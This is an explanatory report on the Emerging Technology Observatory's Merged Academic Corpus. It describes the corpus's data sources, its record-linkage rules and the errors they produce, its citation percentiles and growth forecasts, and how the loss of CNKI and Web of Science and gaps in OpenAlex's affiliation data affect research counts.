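# The Merged Academic Corpus of the Emerging Technology Observatory

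## What the corpus is and what a record contains

The Merged Academic Corpus (MAC) is a database that describes more than 280 million scholarly articles, including journal papers, preprints and conference papers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, builds it by combining several existing databases and joining the records that describe the same work. CSET uses it to count, for example, how many articles on artificial intelligence have authors in a given country, or to find which areas of research are growing fastest. The corpus itself is not public, but CSET publishes many of these counts through the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a free platform it launched in 2022 to turn scattered information about science and technology into usable data.

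### Why one database is not enough

A bibliographic database describes publications, often without containing the publications themselves. A typical record gives the title, the authors and their organizations, the year, the journal or other venue, and the references. Many records also include a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for a document. With enough records, an analyst can measure a field without reading its papers.

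No database covers every publication. Web of Science and Scopus, the two subscription services researchers relied on for decades, lean heavily towards publications in English (Céspedes 2025, *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex*). Newer open catalogues cover more but also have gaps. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, at first had articles from 80 percent of a list of 55,705 active journals that run on Open Journal Systems, publishing software that many regional and non-English journals use (Casey M 2026, *OpenAlex covers nearly every OJS journal*). A month of collecting records directly from the journals' feeds raised the share to 95 percent and the number of their 2025 articles from 1.51 million to 2.10 million, so a count made a month earlier would have missed more than a quarter of the articles now in the catalogue. Another 2,778 journals still have no articles in OpenAlex,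 partly because some journal servers block its harvesting software.

The usual remedy is to search several databases and combine the results. In systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question, reviewers run the same search in several databases and remove the duplicates before screening (Tay, *Could OpenAlex become a single foundational source for evidence synthesis?*). The overlap is large. The Lens, one of the corpus's sources, held 280 million scholarly works in mid-2025, and OpenAlex's main catalogue holds more than 320 million. Those counts add up to more than 600 million, but the MAC, which draws on both and on other sources, has fewer than 300 million articles.

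Even a single database can contain many duplicates. One paper can reach OpenAlex from its publisher, a preprint server, the medical index PubMed and every university repository that keeps a copy. *17 million duplicate works merged* (Casey M, 2026) reports that on November 4, 2026, OpenAlex merged 17,315,197 duplicate works that its earlier method had missed. That method joined records with a shared identifier or, failing that, records with the same title and the same surname for the first author. The second test could not match "Lucie Adenaeuer" in a journal with "Adenäuer, Lucie" in a Zürich repository. It also joined unrelated papers that shared a generic title.

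Any merging procedure can make a false match, which joins two different works, or a missed match, which leaves two records of one work separate. OpenAlex's old rule was right 76.9 percent of the time when it joined two records, and it found 70.7 percent of the copies. The new matcher, a trained language model, is right 99.1 percent of the time and finds 92.2 percent of the copies. It joins a record only when its confidence is at least 99 percent, because OpenAlex finds leftover duplicates easier to repair than wrongly merged papers. CSET's own matching rules can make the same two errors.

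### The present sources

ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus names five sources. OpenAlex grew out of the Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue that Microsoft discontinued in 2021. Its other main supplier, according to OpenAlex's *Overview*, is Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs. Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, gathers papers from hundreds of publishers and archives. *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early public release of 81.1 million English-language papers drawn from Semantic Scholar, 8.1 million of them with full text. The Lens links scholarly works to patents. It had over 165 million patents when Cambia invited offers for the platform in *Acquisition of The Lens Project* (2025). SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, has since acquired it, according to Research Information's *SPIE acquires The Lens to strengthen access to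 patent and research data*. arXiv is a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them.

The fifth source, Papers with Code, is a free collection of machine-learning papers and related resources. Its place in the corpus is uncertain because ETO's *Documentation* for a newer dataset, released in July 2026, lists only the other four sources as the basis of the corpus.

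The five sources differ in the kinds of data they supply as well as in their coverage. Only The Lens, which is also the only source ETO lists as commercial, supplies citations from patents to papers. Only Semantic Scholar and arXiv supply full text. CSET also used the subject tags assigned by arXiv's authors and editors to train its AI classifiers.

ETO puts the corpus at "over 280 million" articles in the corpus's own documentation and "over 287 million" in the *Documentation* for its research clusters. These figures are compatible, since the lower one is only a minimum and the total changes as CSET's software takes in new data, normally every week. The corpus is smaller than OpenAlex's main catalogue, even though that catalogue is one of its sources. OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus* puts the catalogue at more than 320 million works. Differences in what counts as an article probably explain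 part of the gap. CSET counts works from journals, preprint servers and similar venues, whereas OpenAlex also takes records from DataCite, an agency that registers research datasets among other things.

### One article's record

A paper on speech recognition might be posted on arXiv in December 2022, then revised and presented under a new title at a conference in August 2023. Several sources might describe it, with conflicting details. After CSET's software merges their records into one article, it must choose a single value for most fields. The table gives ETO's rules for choosing and the share of all articles that have each field.

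| Field | Share of articles | Rule where the sources disagree |
|---|---|---|
| English title | 68% | Title of the most recent version |
| Title in another language | 30% | Title of the most recent version |
| English abstract | 41% | Abstract of the most recent version |
| Abstract in another language | 9% | Abstract of the most recent version |
| Year | All | Earliest year |
| Venue | 75% | Name that comes last in dictionary order |
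| At least one author | 79% | All authors, minus duplicates |

The invented paper therefore has its 2023 title and its 2022 date. A count by year places it in 2022, when it first appeared. This suits a study of who did something first, but the count will not match one that uses journal or conference dates. The venue rule is cruder, and ETO itself calls it semi-arbitrary. If one source lists the paper under the Interspeech conference and another under Zenodo, a general-purpose repository, the record will show Zenodo because it comes later alphabetically.

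About 3 percent of articles have no title and 51 percent have no abstract. CSET runs a language detector on whatever text is available. After English, the most common language is Japanese for titles, at 5 percent, and Chinese for abstracts, at 3 percent. The language shares overlap because an article can have titles in two languages.

A record lists each author with the organization he or she named on that article, so a professor who moves from Georgetown to Oxford counts for Georgetown on earlier papers and for Oxford on later ones. Authors write the same organization's name in many ways, so CSET uses a program to match names that refer to the same organization, a task known as entity resolution. Where possible, the program attaches a code from the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of research organizations, and takes the organization's country from that list. For organizations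 outside ROR, a CSET model supplies the country.

The corpus has no country for 28 percent of distinct organization names. A garbled affiliation that occurs once counts as much in this figure as a large university, so the share of articles without a country could be quite different. About 21 percent of articles, close to 60 million, have no author data and therefore no affiliation from which to derive a country. Organization type (education, company, nonprofit or government) comes from ROR alone, so a start-up that ROR does not list will not be labeled a company.

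CSET scores every article against 19 broad disciplines and 281 narrower fields and keeps the three highest-scoring of each. Separate models label articles that concern technologies such as AI, robotics or cybersecurity. The record also holds identifiers, full text where a source provides it, and lists of the articles that the article cites and those that cite it.

### What a missing abstract costs

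Half of the corpus has no abstract, which weakens both the merging and the labelling. CSET's matching procedure compares records on six fields, including the abstract, and ETO warns that it succeeds less often when fields are empty. If one source lists a paper under a Chinese title and another under an English one, the titles cannot match. If the abstract and the DOI are also missing, only the references, the year and the authors' surnames are left to compare.

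CSET's models label articles from their titles and abstracts. The abstract provides most of the evidence, since a title such as "A new approach to sequence modelling" could belong to genetics as easily as to machine learning. In the corpus, 68 percent of articles have an English title but only 41 percent have an English abstract, so at least 27 percent, or some 75 million articles, have an English title but no English abstract. These rates cover all years, whereas the AI models run only on articles from 2010 onwards, for which English titles and abstracts may be more common.

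OpenAlex has measured the effect of a missing abstract on a similar task, assigning keywords by machine. In *OpenAlex keywords are finally good*, Jason (2026) reported that an independent judge rated 94 percent of the keywords accurate for works with an abstract and 78 percent for works without one. CSET uses different models and assigns AI labels rather than keywords, so these figures are better evidence that its accuracy falls without an abstract than of how much it falls. CSET does not run its AI models on articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract.

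### Citation percentiles

Older articles have had longer to collect citations, so CSET compares each article only with others from the same year. An article's percentile is roughly the share of that year's articles with fewer citations.

Suppose only ten articles appeared in 2018, with 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 40 and 200 citations, and only ten appeared in 2025, with 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The 2018 article with five citations has more citations than five of that year's ten articles, so it is at the 50th percentile. The 2025 article with five citations has more citations than the other nine from its year, so it is at the 90th.

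Failing to merge two records of the same article distorts the citation percentile. The 2018 article with eight citations has more citations than six of the year's ten records, which puts it at the 60th percentile. If the corpus held it as two unmerged records with four citations each, there would be eleven records for the year, and each of the two would have more citations than five of them, putting both near the 45th percentile.

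The measure also pools all subjects, so a mathematics paper is ranked against papers from medicine, where reference lists are longer and citations accumulate faster. ETO also publishes data on research clusters, which are groups of articles that an algorithm forms from citations and text similarity. This data includes a second percentile that compares an article only with others from the same field and year. For articles that appear in The Lens, CSET also calculates a percentile for citations from patents.

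### What outsiders can obtain

Licences for commercial data keep the raw corpus private. Outsiders can see parts of it through ETO's online tools, and two releases go further.

The first is an overlay for OpenAlex. CSET attaches its labels to OpenAlex's public record numbers, so anyone can download the file and join it to OpenAlex's own data. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the overlay, it covers every OpenAlex work and gives the language of the title and abstract, along with eight true-or-false labels: AI, natural language processing, computer vision, robotics, cybersecurity, AI safety, large language models, and chip design and fabrication. CSET (2026) published version 5.17.0, a 2.8-gigabyte file, on May 25. ETO describes the updates as monthly, but the version number rose by only three in the seven months after CSET (2025) published version 5.14.0 the previous October.

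The overlay file omits empty values, so a missing value does not mean "false". A missing AI label means that CSET's models never ran on the work, usually because it had no English text. A missing AI-safety label means that the work did not count as AI. Treating a missing AI label as "false" would class a large body of non-English research as unrelated to AI.

Outsiders can use the overlay and the affiliations in OpenAlex to count AI articles by country. Their counts may differ from CSET's published numbers because the overlay omits CSET's cleaned affiliations and any articles that are not in OpenAlex, and it does not show which records CSET merged.

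ETO published the second release, a dataset of research and patent clusters, on Zenodo on July 16, 2026. It groups the corpus into about 91,000 research clusters, and a separate set of patent documents from The Lens and the patent database PATSTAT into about 116,000 patent clusters. For each research cluster, ETO provides a title and summary written by a language model, the number of articles, the main fields, and the leading authors, organizations, countries and venues. CSET keeps a fuller version for its own tools. That version is not public, and it includes growth ratings and forecasts, which are not in the public field list. The public file gives DOIs and OpenAlex IDs for each cluster's top papers, so a user can look up the overlay's labels for those papers but not for the rest of the cluster.

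## The first merged corpus and how duplicates are found, 2019 to 2022

The research clusters that ETO released in July 2026 continue one of CSET's earliest uses of its merged corpus. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) combined four databases: Web of Science, the Microsoft Academic Graph, the commercial database Dimensions, and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), which covers Chinese-language journals. They grouped 104.9 million articles into about 127,000 clusters and forecast which would grow fastest. CSET has since lost or replaced all four sources.

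The merged corpus probably dates from 2020, though CSET may have had an unpublished merged version earlier. In spring 2019, CSET was already searching publications for AI research with a list of 100 keywords and patterns. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) still applied their AI-labelling model only to Web of Science, using data from January 28, 2020. They added Dimensions and the Microsoft Academic Graph in a revised version of the paper. Rahkovsky and colleagues clustered a corpus snapshot from October 2020.

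### From 383 million records to 105 million articles

CSET's matching procedure reduced the four databases' combined 382.8 million records to 237.6 million documents. Merging cut the number of items with English text by 48 percent, those with Chinese text by 54 percent, and those with Japanese text by only 7 percent. Perhaps few Japanese records had duplicates, or perhaps the procedure failed to recognise them, since 96 percent of the Japanese documents had no observed citations and 97 percent had no country. Rahkovsky and colleagues thought that most of these documents were probably not scientific articles.

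The clusters covered 44 percent of the 237.6 million merged documents. More than half were dropped before clustering, mainly because they had no citation links. CNKI's data came without links, so CSET created them by comparing the references in CNKI's full texts with the titles in all four databases. This matched about half of the non-Chinese references, compared with about 75 percent for Web of Science. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* (2021) puts the merged dataset at roughly 90 percent of the world's scientific literature but does not explain the figure.

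To form the clusters, Rahkovsky and colleagues began with 54.7 million articles that had at least one reference and one citation, connected by about 1.4 billion citation links. They used the Leiden algorithm to find groups with more internal links than chance would produce, and tuned it to give groups of several hundred articles on average. They dissolved groups with fewer than 50 articles, which left 126,915 clusters. They then assigned each remaining article to the cluster with which it shared the most citation links, leaving out about four million articles whose links were too weak.

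The algorithm involves chance, so each run divides the literature a little differently. As a test, the researchers checked what share of a review article's references fell in the same cluster as the review, assuming that a review covers one topic. The average was 24 percent and hardly changed between runs, so the runs were about equally good by this measure. A topic that a specialist would regard as one area, such as self-driving cars, could also be split across several clusters.

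### Forecasting which clusters would grow

Rahkovsky and colleagues counted a cluster as AI if AI articles made up more than half of it. They found 600 such clusters with at least 20 publications in the year to May 2020, and forecast "extreme growth" for 161 of them by May 2023. Extreme growth meant a rise of at least 8 percent a year in a cluster's share of the world's publications.

The threshold and most of the method come from *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), which is based on Scopus data. Business analysts had long used 10 percent annual revenue growth to identify promising markets. The number of publications worldwide was growing by about 2 percent a year, so a cluster whose share grew by 8 percent each year would grow by about 10 percent in number of publications.

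The forecast combines four measures of a cluster:

| Measure | What it captures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Paper vitality | How recent its articles are | 0.473 |
| Growth stage | How recently its share of world publications peaked | 0.292 |
| Top sources | How many articles it has in 250 highly cited journals and conferences | 0.113 |
| Citation vitality | How recent the works it cites are | 0.100 |

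Paper vitality is the average of 1/(age + 1) over a cluster's articles, so an article from the current year counts as 1 and a four-year-old article as 1/5. Growth stage is 1/(1 + years since the peak). CSET standardized all four measures by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then multiplied each by its weight and added the results. The paper calls the sum a probability, but it works as a ranking score and can exceed 1. CSET ranked the 55,975 clusters that had at least 20 recent publications and selected the top 2,000.

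A recent peak is a strong sign of further growth. In the Scopus data, 18 percent of the larger clusters whose share was at its peak in 2013 went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 7 percent of those that had peaked in 2012 and 2 percent of those that had peaked in 2011. The weight for citation vitality has less support, because Klavans and colleagues estimated the value of 0.100 for the change in the age of a cluster's references, whereas Rahkovsky and colleagues applied it to the age itself.

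Both teams scored their forecasts with the critical success index, a measure from meteorology that divides the number of correct forecasts by the total of correct forecasts, false alarms and missed events. A forecaster who predicts three storms, gets one right and fails to predict another scores 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 25 percent. Klavans and colleagues considered 25 percent the state of the art for predicting storms three days ahead and made it their benchmark. Their method met it in six of nine broad fields. Eight of the ten computing clusters it ranked highest in 2014 grew exceptionally over the next three years.

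The method did worse on CSET's merged corpus. Rahkovsky and colleagues tested it on three overlapping periods between 2014 and 2019, and it scored 17 percent on average. It averaged 19 percent on AI clusters, but individual results ranged from 8 to 43 percent, mainly because the make-up of those clusters changed from run to run. If a model selects as many clusters as actually grow, a score of 19 percent means about a third of its selections are right. At that rate, about 50 of the 161 AI clusters would have grown as forecast. The researchers attributed the lower scores to sparser citation links between the four databases, which made the clusters less distinct.

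The paper used the forecasts to compare research funders. Twenty-seven percent of all AI clusters had a forecast of extreme growth. The share was 35 percent among clusters where the US National Science Foundation funded more than its median share of articles, and 22 percent among the corresponding clusters for the European Commission. Most of the forecasts were likely to be wrong, so these differences are weak evidence about who funded the areas that grew.

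The forecast period ended in May 2023, but CSET does not appear to have published how many of the 161 clusters met the threshold. Klavans and colleagues also planned to score their 2018 forecasts but apparently have not published the results. CSET did compare past growth with forecasts across all fields. Over the previous three years, 50,076 clusters had grown by at least 8 percent a year, while the model forecast such growth for 4,187. These figures cover different periods, so comparing them does not test the forecasts.

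### How the matching rules changed

In 2021, CSET compared records on six fields: title, abstract, year, authors' surnames, DOI and references. Its software joined two records if any three fields matched, although it compared references only within a single database. It then looked for records from the same year with nearly identical titles and abstracts. *Multi-label Classification of Scientific Research Documents Across Domains and Languages* (Toney-Wails and Dunham, 2022) still described the three-field rule in October 2022. By then, CSET had added arXiv and Papers with Code to the sources.

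The rule has since changed. ETO's documentation and CSET's *Article Linking*, the public code repository georgetown-cset/article-linking, describe the present procedure:

1. The software leaves out certain types of record. From OpenAlex it drops datasets, peer reviews and grants. From Semantic Scholar it drops datasets, editorials, letters and comments, news and reviews.
2. It removes accents, punctuation, numbers, spaces and web formatting from titles and abstracts, so that small differences in typing do not prevent a match. It cleans surnames in a similar way.
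3. It sets aside titles, abstracts and DOIs that occur more than ten times in the corpus.
4. It joins two records if they share at least two of title, abstract, references and DOI. One of these four is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. Two empty fields do not count as a match.
5. It joins records from the same year if their titles and abstracts have nearly identical fingerprints.
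6. It joins records that a source has already linked to each other across databases.

The fingerprints in step 5 are made with a method called simhash. The software slides a three-character window along the text and converts each group of three characters into a string of ones and zeros. Each position in the fingerprint takes the digit that is most common in that position across the strings. Suppose the word "robot" gives the groups "rob", "obo" and "bot", which convert to 1011, 1001 and 0011. The fingerprint is then 1011. The word "robots" adds the group "ots", and if that converts to 1110, the fingerprint stays the same. Real fingerprints are much longer. CSET accepts a difference in at most two positions, so correcting a typing error in an abstract will usually not prevent a match. The repository's description leaves simhash out, though ETO's documentation includes it.

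The present rule is looser than the old one, which joined records that shared any three of the six fields. Two records now need to share a title, abstract, DOI or set of references, plus one other field. Any pair that shares three fields passes this test, because only the year and the surnames fall outside that group. Except where step 3 intervenes, the software therefore joins every pair that the old rule would have joined, as well as some pairs that share only two fields. This should reduce missed matches but increase false ones.

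Step 3 prevents some false matches. Without it, two chapters called "Introduction" from the same year would become one article. It can also cause missed matches, since a paper with copies in a dozen university repositories may have its title on more than ten records. According to ETO's documentation, the software sets aside the whole record, whereas according to the repository it ignores only the repeated value, so the record could still match on other fields.

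Removing numbers from titles can also cause false matches. "Speech corpora, part 1" and "Speech corpora, part 2" become the same title, and the rule joins them if the same team wrote both.

### Five invented records

The following records show what the rule can get right and wrong. P, Q and R stand for three different abstracts, and none of the records includes references.

| Record | Title | Abstract | Authors | Year | DOI |
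|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a preprint | Recognising whispered speech | P | Chen, Liu | 2022 | None |
| B, its conference version | Whisper recognition on small devices | P | Chen, Liu | 2023 | 101 |
| C, a Chinese record of B | B's title in Chinese | None | The same names in Chinese characters | 2023 | None |
| D, a paper from Brazil | Challenges in speech technology | Q | Silva | 2023 | 102 |
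| E, a paper from Poland | Challenges in speech technology | R | Nowak | 2023 | 103 |

The software joins A and B because they share an abstract and the authors' surnames. The 2021 rule required three matches, so it would have kept them separate. If Chen and Liu had rewritten the abstract as well as the title, only their surnames would match, and the records would remain separate unless a source had linked them.

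C shares only the year with B, so the software misses the match. The corpus then has two articles for one piece of work, dated 2022 and 2023. Another source's record could repair this if it listed the paper with B's DOI and C's Chinese title, and dated it 2023. That record would match both B and C, and all four records would become one article.

D and E are different papers, but the procedure would merge them because they share a title and a year. Neither description of the procedure mentions a check for conflicting authors or DOIs. The merged article would list Silva and Nowak as co-authors, and a count of international collaborations would wrongly include it as a Brazilian-Polish paper. The 2021 rule would have kept D and E separate.

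### Merged identifiers

CSET gives each group of matched records a single merged identifier and keeps a list of the source records in the group. New data can change the groups. A group keeps its identifier if it only gains records, but gets a new one if it loses a record or if the software joins it to another group.

Suppose records A and B share the identifier M1, and record C has M2. If new data connect C to the others, the merged article gets a new identifier, M3. If a source later deletes C, the article gets M4, even though it again consists of only A and B. An analyst who had saved M1 would no longer find it in the corpus.

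Giving a changed group a new identifier is inconvenient for anyone tracking articles over time, but it makes CSET's later programs choose the article's title and assign its subject labels again. Otherwise an article could keep a label based on the abstract of a record that no longer belongs to it. Linkage takes considerable computing. CSET's *Data Orchestration for Emerging Technology Analysis* (2024) lists it among CSET's long-running tasks and describes tables with hundreds of millions to billions of records.

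### Choosing between conflicting details

CSET applies its rules for the year, title, abstract and venue separately. If the conference record of a paper has no abstract, the merged article can combine the conference title with the preprint's abstract and date.

Taking the earliest year can change counts for past years. If a source adds a 2022 preprint of a paper that the corpus had dated 2023, the paper moves to 2022. A mistake in one source can also misdate a paper. If four sources give 2023 and one mistakenly gives 2003, the corpus uses 2003.

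Choosing the venue name that comes last in dictionary order distorts comparisons between conferences. Many AI papers appear both on arXiv and at a conference such as AAAI or NeurIPS. In ordinary alphabetical order, AAAI comes before arXiv and NeurIPS comes after it, so a paper listed under arXiv and AAAI counts towards arXiv, while one listed under arXiv and NeurIPS counts towards NeurIPS. A ranking of conferences by number of papers would therefore undercount AAAI.

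To find repeated names in the combined author lists, CSET first puts the names in a common form, for example by turning "Doe, Jane" into "Jane Doe". It also compares affiliations and personal identifiers where the sources supply them.

### How often the matching goes wrong

ETO tested several versions of the matching rules on pairs of records that people had checked by hand. Some pairs were true duplicates, and others looked similar but described different works. The similar pairs were a demanding test for false matches, because a loose rule would wrongly match papers like D and E. CSET chose the current method after repeated rounds of testing.

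ETO's documentation gives neither the number of pairs nor the results. ETO's 2022 plan, *Our roadmap for the Map of Science and Merged Academic Corpus*, promised to reduce false and missed matches by refining the use of article metadata. It described these errors as already at "low levels" but gave no figures. Good results on the test pairs would show how common errors are in the whole corpus only if the pairs were a representative sample. Records like C, which have almost nothing in common with their duplicates, are especially hard to find for such a test.

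OpenAlex formerly used a roughly comparable method, which fell back on matching the title and the first author's surname, and it got nearly a quarter of its merges wrong. CSET's rule accepts a match on title and year alone. A shared year is weaker evidence than a shared surname, since the corpus adds millions of articles annually. CSET's filter for common titles should prevent many of the resulting errors, but it misses generic titles that occur ten times or fewer.

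## Sources lost and replaced, 2021 to 2026

The corpus no longer draws on any of the four databases that made it up in October 2020. In May 2022 it held more than 270 million documents from six sources, according to CSET's documentation for the Country Activity Tracker, a tool that compares countries' AI research, patents and investment. Today it holds over 280 million articles from four or five sources, and only arXiv and perhaps Papers with Code remain from the 2022 list. The total grew while most of the sources changed, so it doesn't reliably show what the corpus lost.

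| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Microsoft discontinues the Microsoft Academic Graph |
| May 2022 | CSET lists six sources: the Microsoft Academic Graph, Web of Science, Dimensions, CNKI, arXiv and Papers with Code |
| April 2023 | CNKI restricts access from abroad |
| November 2023 | ETO documents a new set of sources, with OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and The Lens in place of the Microsoft Academic Graph, Dimensions and CNKI |
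| June 2025 | The board of Cambia, which owns The Lens, agrees to transfer it; SPIE later acquires it |
| July 2025 | Papers with Code closes |
| October 2025 | CSET removes Web of Science and introduces its own affiliation data |
| November 2025 | OpenAlex launches a rewritten system |
| July 2026 | ETO's documentation for its research clusters lists four sources, without Papers with Code |

### The new line-up of 2023

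CSET still listed the Microsoft Academic Graph as a source in May 2022, the year after Microsoft discontinued it. Because the graph no longer supplied new articles, the corpus had to rely on its other five sources for recent work until CSET adopted OpenAlex. In late 2023 ETO announced that the corpus's sources were now OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens, Web of Science, arXiv and Papers with Code.

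Dimensions had disappeared from the list sometime in the preceding 18 months. The announcement does not mention this, and CSET does not appear to have given a reason anywhere else. The Lens, which is also commercial, may have replaced it. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* advises analysts to be open about their sources and why they chose them. By that standard, CSET should have at least briefly acknowledged the loss of Dimensions.

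### What CNKI contributed

CNKI, which Tsinghua University founded in 1999, provides access to more than 90 percent of China's academic journals, according to Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study. Here's why*. In March 2023, the University of California, San Diego told its staff and students that they would lose access to five CNKI databases on April 1. CrossAsia, a German provider, told its customers they would lose four. The restrictions seemed to follow from an investigation by China's internet regulator, which had accused CNKI of exposing sensitive information about major projects and key technological trends. ETO has not said exactly when or how CSET lost CNKI, only that it and many other organizations outside China can no longer access such sources, so the 2023 restrictions are the likely cause.

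CSET had included CNKI because its other sources were mostly in English. *Counting AI Research* examined how much this choice mattered by counting AI publications in the merged corpus over time, with and without CNKI. It did not consider citations. The comparison isolates CNKI's contribution well because both counts come from the same corpus.

Two later figures give a rough idea of the scale. Stanford University's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* used CSET's data from the CNKI period and showed about 496,000 AI publications in English or Chinese for 2021. ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online tool for publication counts, listed 1,340,744 English-language AI articles for 2017 to 2022 as of its December 2024 update, with the annual count growing 132 percent from 2017 to 2022. If growth was steady, about 276,000 of those articles were from 2021, or 56 percent of the Stanford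 figure.

The loss of CNKI may not account for the whole difference of 220,000, because CSET had also replaced other sources and changed the model that labels AI articles. But a gap this large suggests that Chinese-language work was a large part of the earlier count. Getting CNKI back would not be enough to restore that count, because CSET's current AI models skip articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract.

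After the loss, ETO's Map of Science still covered over 16 million publications with Chinese affiliations. This figure includes papers that researchers in China published in English, so it does not measure how much of the Chinese-language literature remained. ETO tells users to be especially careful with data on Chinese organizations, funders and authors.

The missing articles are mostly by authors in China, so the corpus undercounts Chinese research, especially from organizations that publish mainly in Chinese. The size of the undercount is harder to predict. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that China led the world in AI articles even in the English-language data, and the missing articles would widen that lead. The same analysis ranked the United States first when it counted only highly cited articles. That result is harder to correct because the corpus also lost the citations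 in CNKI's journals, which probably went disproportionately to Chinese work.

### Removing Web of Science

CSET removed Web of Science in October 2025 as part of a move towards open data. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, this removed roughly 7 percent of the publications in the corpus as of May 2025, or around 20 million articles if the corpus was then about its present size. ETO expected to be able to offer more data for download because it would no longer have to work around Web of Science's licence.

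ETO checked the loss and found it "relatively uniform across regions and fields", with no notable effect on aggregate figures. This is reassuring for broad comparisons, such as Europe's share of chemistry, but less so for smaller units, because a region's total can hide uneven losses within it. Suppose a region has two countries, one that loses 450 of its 9,000 articles (5 percent) and another that loses 250 of its 1,000 (25 percent). The region as a whole loses 7 percent, the same as the average. ETO did not publish the figures behind its check, so users cannot repeat it for one country, university or year.

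The check also covered which articles disappeared from the corpus. Many other articles stayed because another source had them, but they lost whatever only Web of Science had supplied, which for some may have been the abstract or the affiliations. A Web of Science record could also have been the only link between two other records of the same article, such as one with a Chinese title and one with an English title. Without that link, the software would treat them as two articles.

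### Papers with Code and The Lens

Papers with Code can no longer supply new data. Meta closed the site in July 2025, and its address now leads to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Hugging Face hosts a public archive of the site's data, with files from the end of that month. The corpus's documentation still lists the source, perhaps because CSET uses an old copy or has not updated the page. Either way, the corpus probably lost few articles, since CSET notes that some of its sources largely duplicate others and that it keeps them for the extra data they carry.

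The Lens matters more because no other source supplies citations from patents. Cambia had been planning since a strategic review in March 2024 to give up The Lens in order to return to biological research. SPIE's takeover removes the immediate risk that The Lens would close for lack of an owner, but CSET still depends on SPIE's licence terms. CSET has not announced any change to its use of The Lens.

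### From a written name to a country

CSET once relied mainly on affiliations that its suppliers had already cleaned. Since October 2025 it has started instead from the raw text, the organization's name as the author or publisher wrote it. In ETO's examples, authors at one company might write "Google", "Google UK" or "AI Team - Google Research". CSET's program converts each to a standard name before looking up the country in the Research Organization Registry (ROR). If it can't find the country there, it infers one. A conversion table then replaces variants such as "USA" and "U.S." with one country name.

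The country assigned to an article is the organization's, which may not be where the author works. If the program matches a researcher in Zürich to the code for an American parent company, the article counts for the United States. The corpus also keeps subsidiaries separate from their parents, so anyone counting Google's articles has to add up Google Research, Google Cloud and the rest. CSET uses ISO 3166-1 country codes, which give Hong Kong a separate code, so a count for China may leave out Hong Kong.

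The new method added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organization affiliations. ETO says the method outperforms the old data but does not give an accuracy rate. Some publication counts nevertheless fell, which ETO attributes to corrected affiliations. This is plausible, because if a supplier had assigned a paper from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to the University of Cambridge, the correction would lower Britain's count by one and raise that of the United States by one.

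Corrections are unlikely to be the only reason. The same update removed 7 percent of all publications, while 3.5 million new country affiliations could reach little more than 1 percent of the corpus even if each belonged to a different article. ETO's finding that aggregate figures hardly changed could still be right if its tools do not count most of the lost articles, such as older ones or those without a country. Because CSET changed its sources, affiliations and research-field model all at once, users cannot tell from the published totals which change altered a particular count.

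Many organizations still have no country assigned after the update, so a country's total is best read as a minimum. Two countries' totals are comparable only if the missing data affects both about equally.

### Faults inherited from OpenAlex

A month after CSET gave up Web of Science, OpenAlex replaced the software behind its catalogue with a new system, Walden, which added 190 million works. Users soon complained that affiliations were missing. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) compared a copy of the catalogue from September 2025 with one from after the change. It checked how many of 13.5 million articles published from 2018 to 2025 in the journals of 25 publishers had at least one identified institution.

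| Articles | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2023, all 25 publishers | 95% | 84% |
| Published in 2025, all 25 publishers | 61% | 54% |
| Published in 2025, Elsevier only | About a third | 6.3% |

The decline began before the rewrite, with articles from 2024, and the rewrite made it worse. Jahn mainly attributes it to Elsevier and Springer Nature not sending affiliations to Crossref, the agency that supplies much of OpenAlex's data. Wiley does send them, and its coverage stayed stable. This cannot fully explain the decline, because before the rewrite OpenAlex had affiliations for 94 percent of Elsevier's articles from 2023, and it then lost some of them.

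OpenAlex has since restored some of the missing affiliations. On December 15, 2025, Jahn looked up 500 of the Elsevier articles from 2025 that had lacked affiliations and found that about a quarter now had them. If the sample was typical, coverage had risen from 6 to about 30 percent, roughly its level before the rewrite. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports a larger repair in early 2026, when staff added 23.9 million affiliation texts to the table that links them to institutions. This restored the institutions for about 20 million works. The post gives no figure for Elsevier, and missing country codes were still on the list of problems to fix.

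The faults in OpenAlex's table of institutions matter less for the Merged Academic Corpus, because CSET does not need the table. Its own program identifies organizations from the raw text. But Jahn found that the raw text had also become scarcer, and the program cannot identify an organization when that text is missing. Both problems affect people who combine CSET's public labels with OpenAlex's affiliations.

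The corpus's other sources could fill some of the gaps. The full texts from Semantic Scholar and arXiv often include the authors' organizations, but ETO says it relies on its sources to extract affiliations and does not describe extracting them from the papers itself. Web of Science might have helped if CSET had kept it. CSET has not published what share of the corpus's recent Elsevier articles have a country listed, so the extent of the problem among those articles is unknown.

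Suppose that two countries each produced 1,000 articles in 2025, with 300 of the first country's and 100 of the second's in Elsevier journals. If only 6.3 percent of the Elsevier articles have affiliations and all the non-Elsevier articles do, the first country's count is 719 and the second's is 906. The missing affiliations probably affect counts of AI research less than counts of medicine or chemistry, because so much AI research appears at conferences and on arXiv.

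Other faults in OpenAlex can reach the corpus in the same way. In early 2026, OpenAlex staff corrected 44 million works that the catalogue had assigned to the wrong repository. This error could have affected the corpus's venue names. They also found about 3 million abstracts from 2024 to 2026 that their software had collected but never released. Unless another source had those abstracts, CSET's models had to classify the articles from their titles alone.

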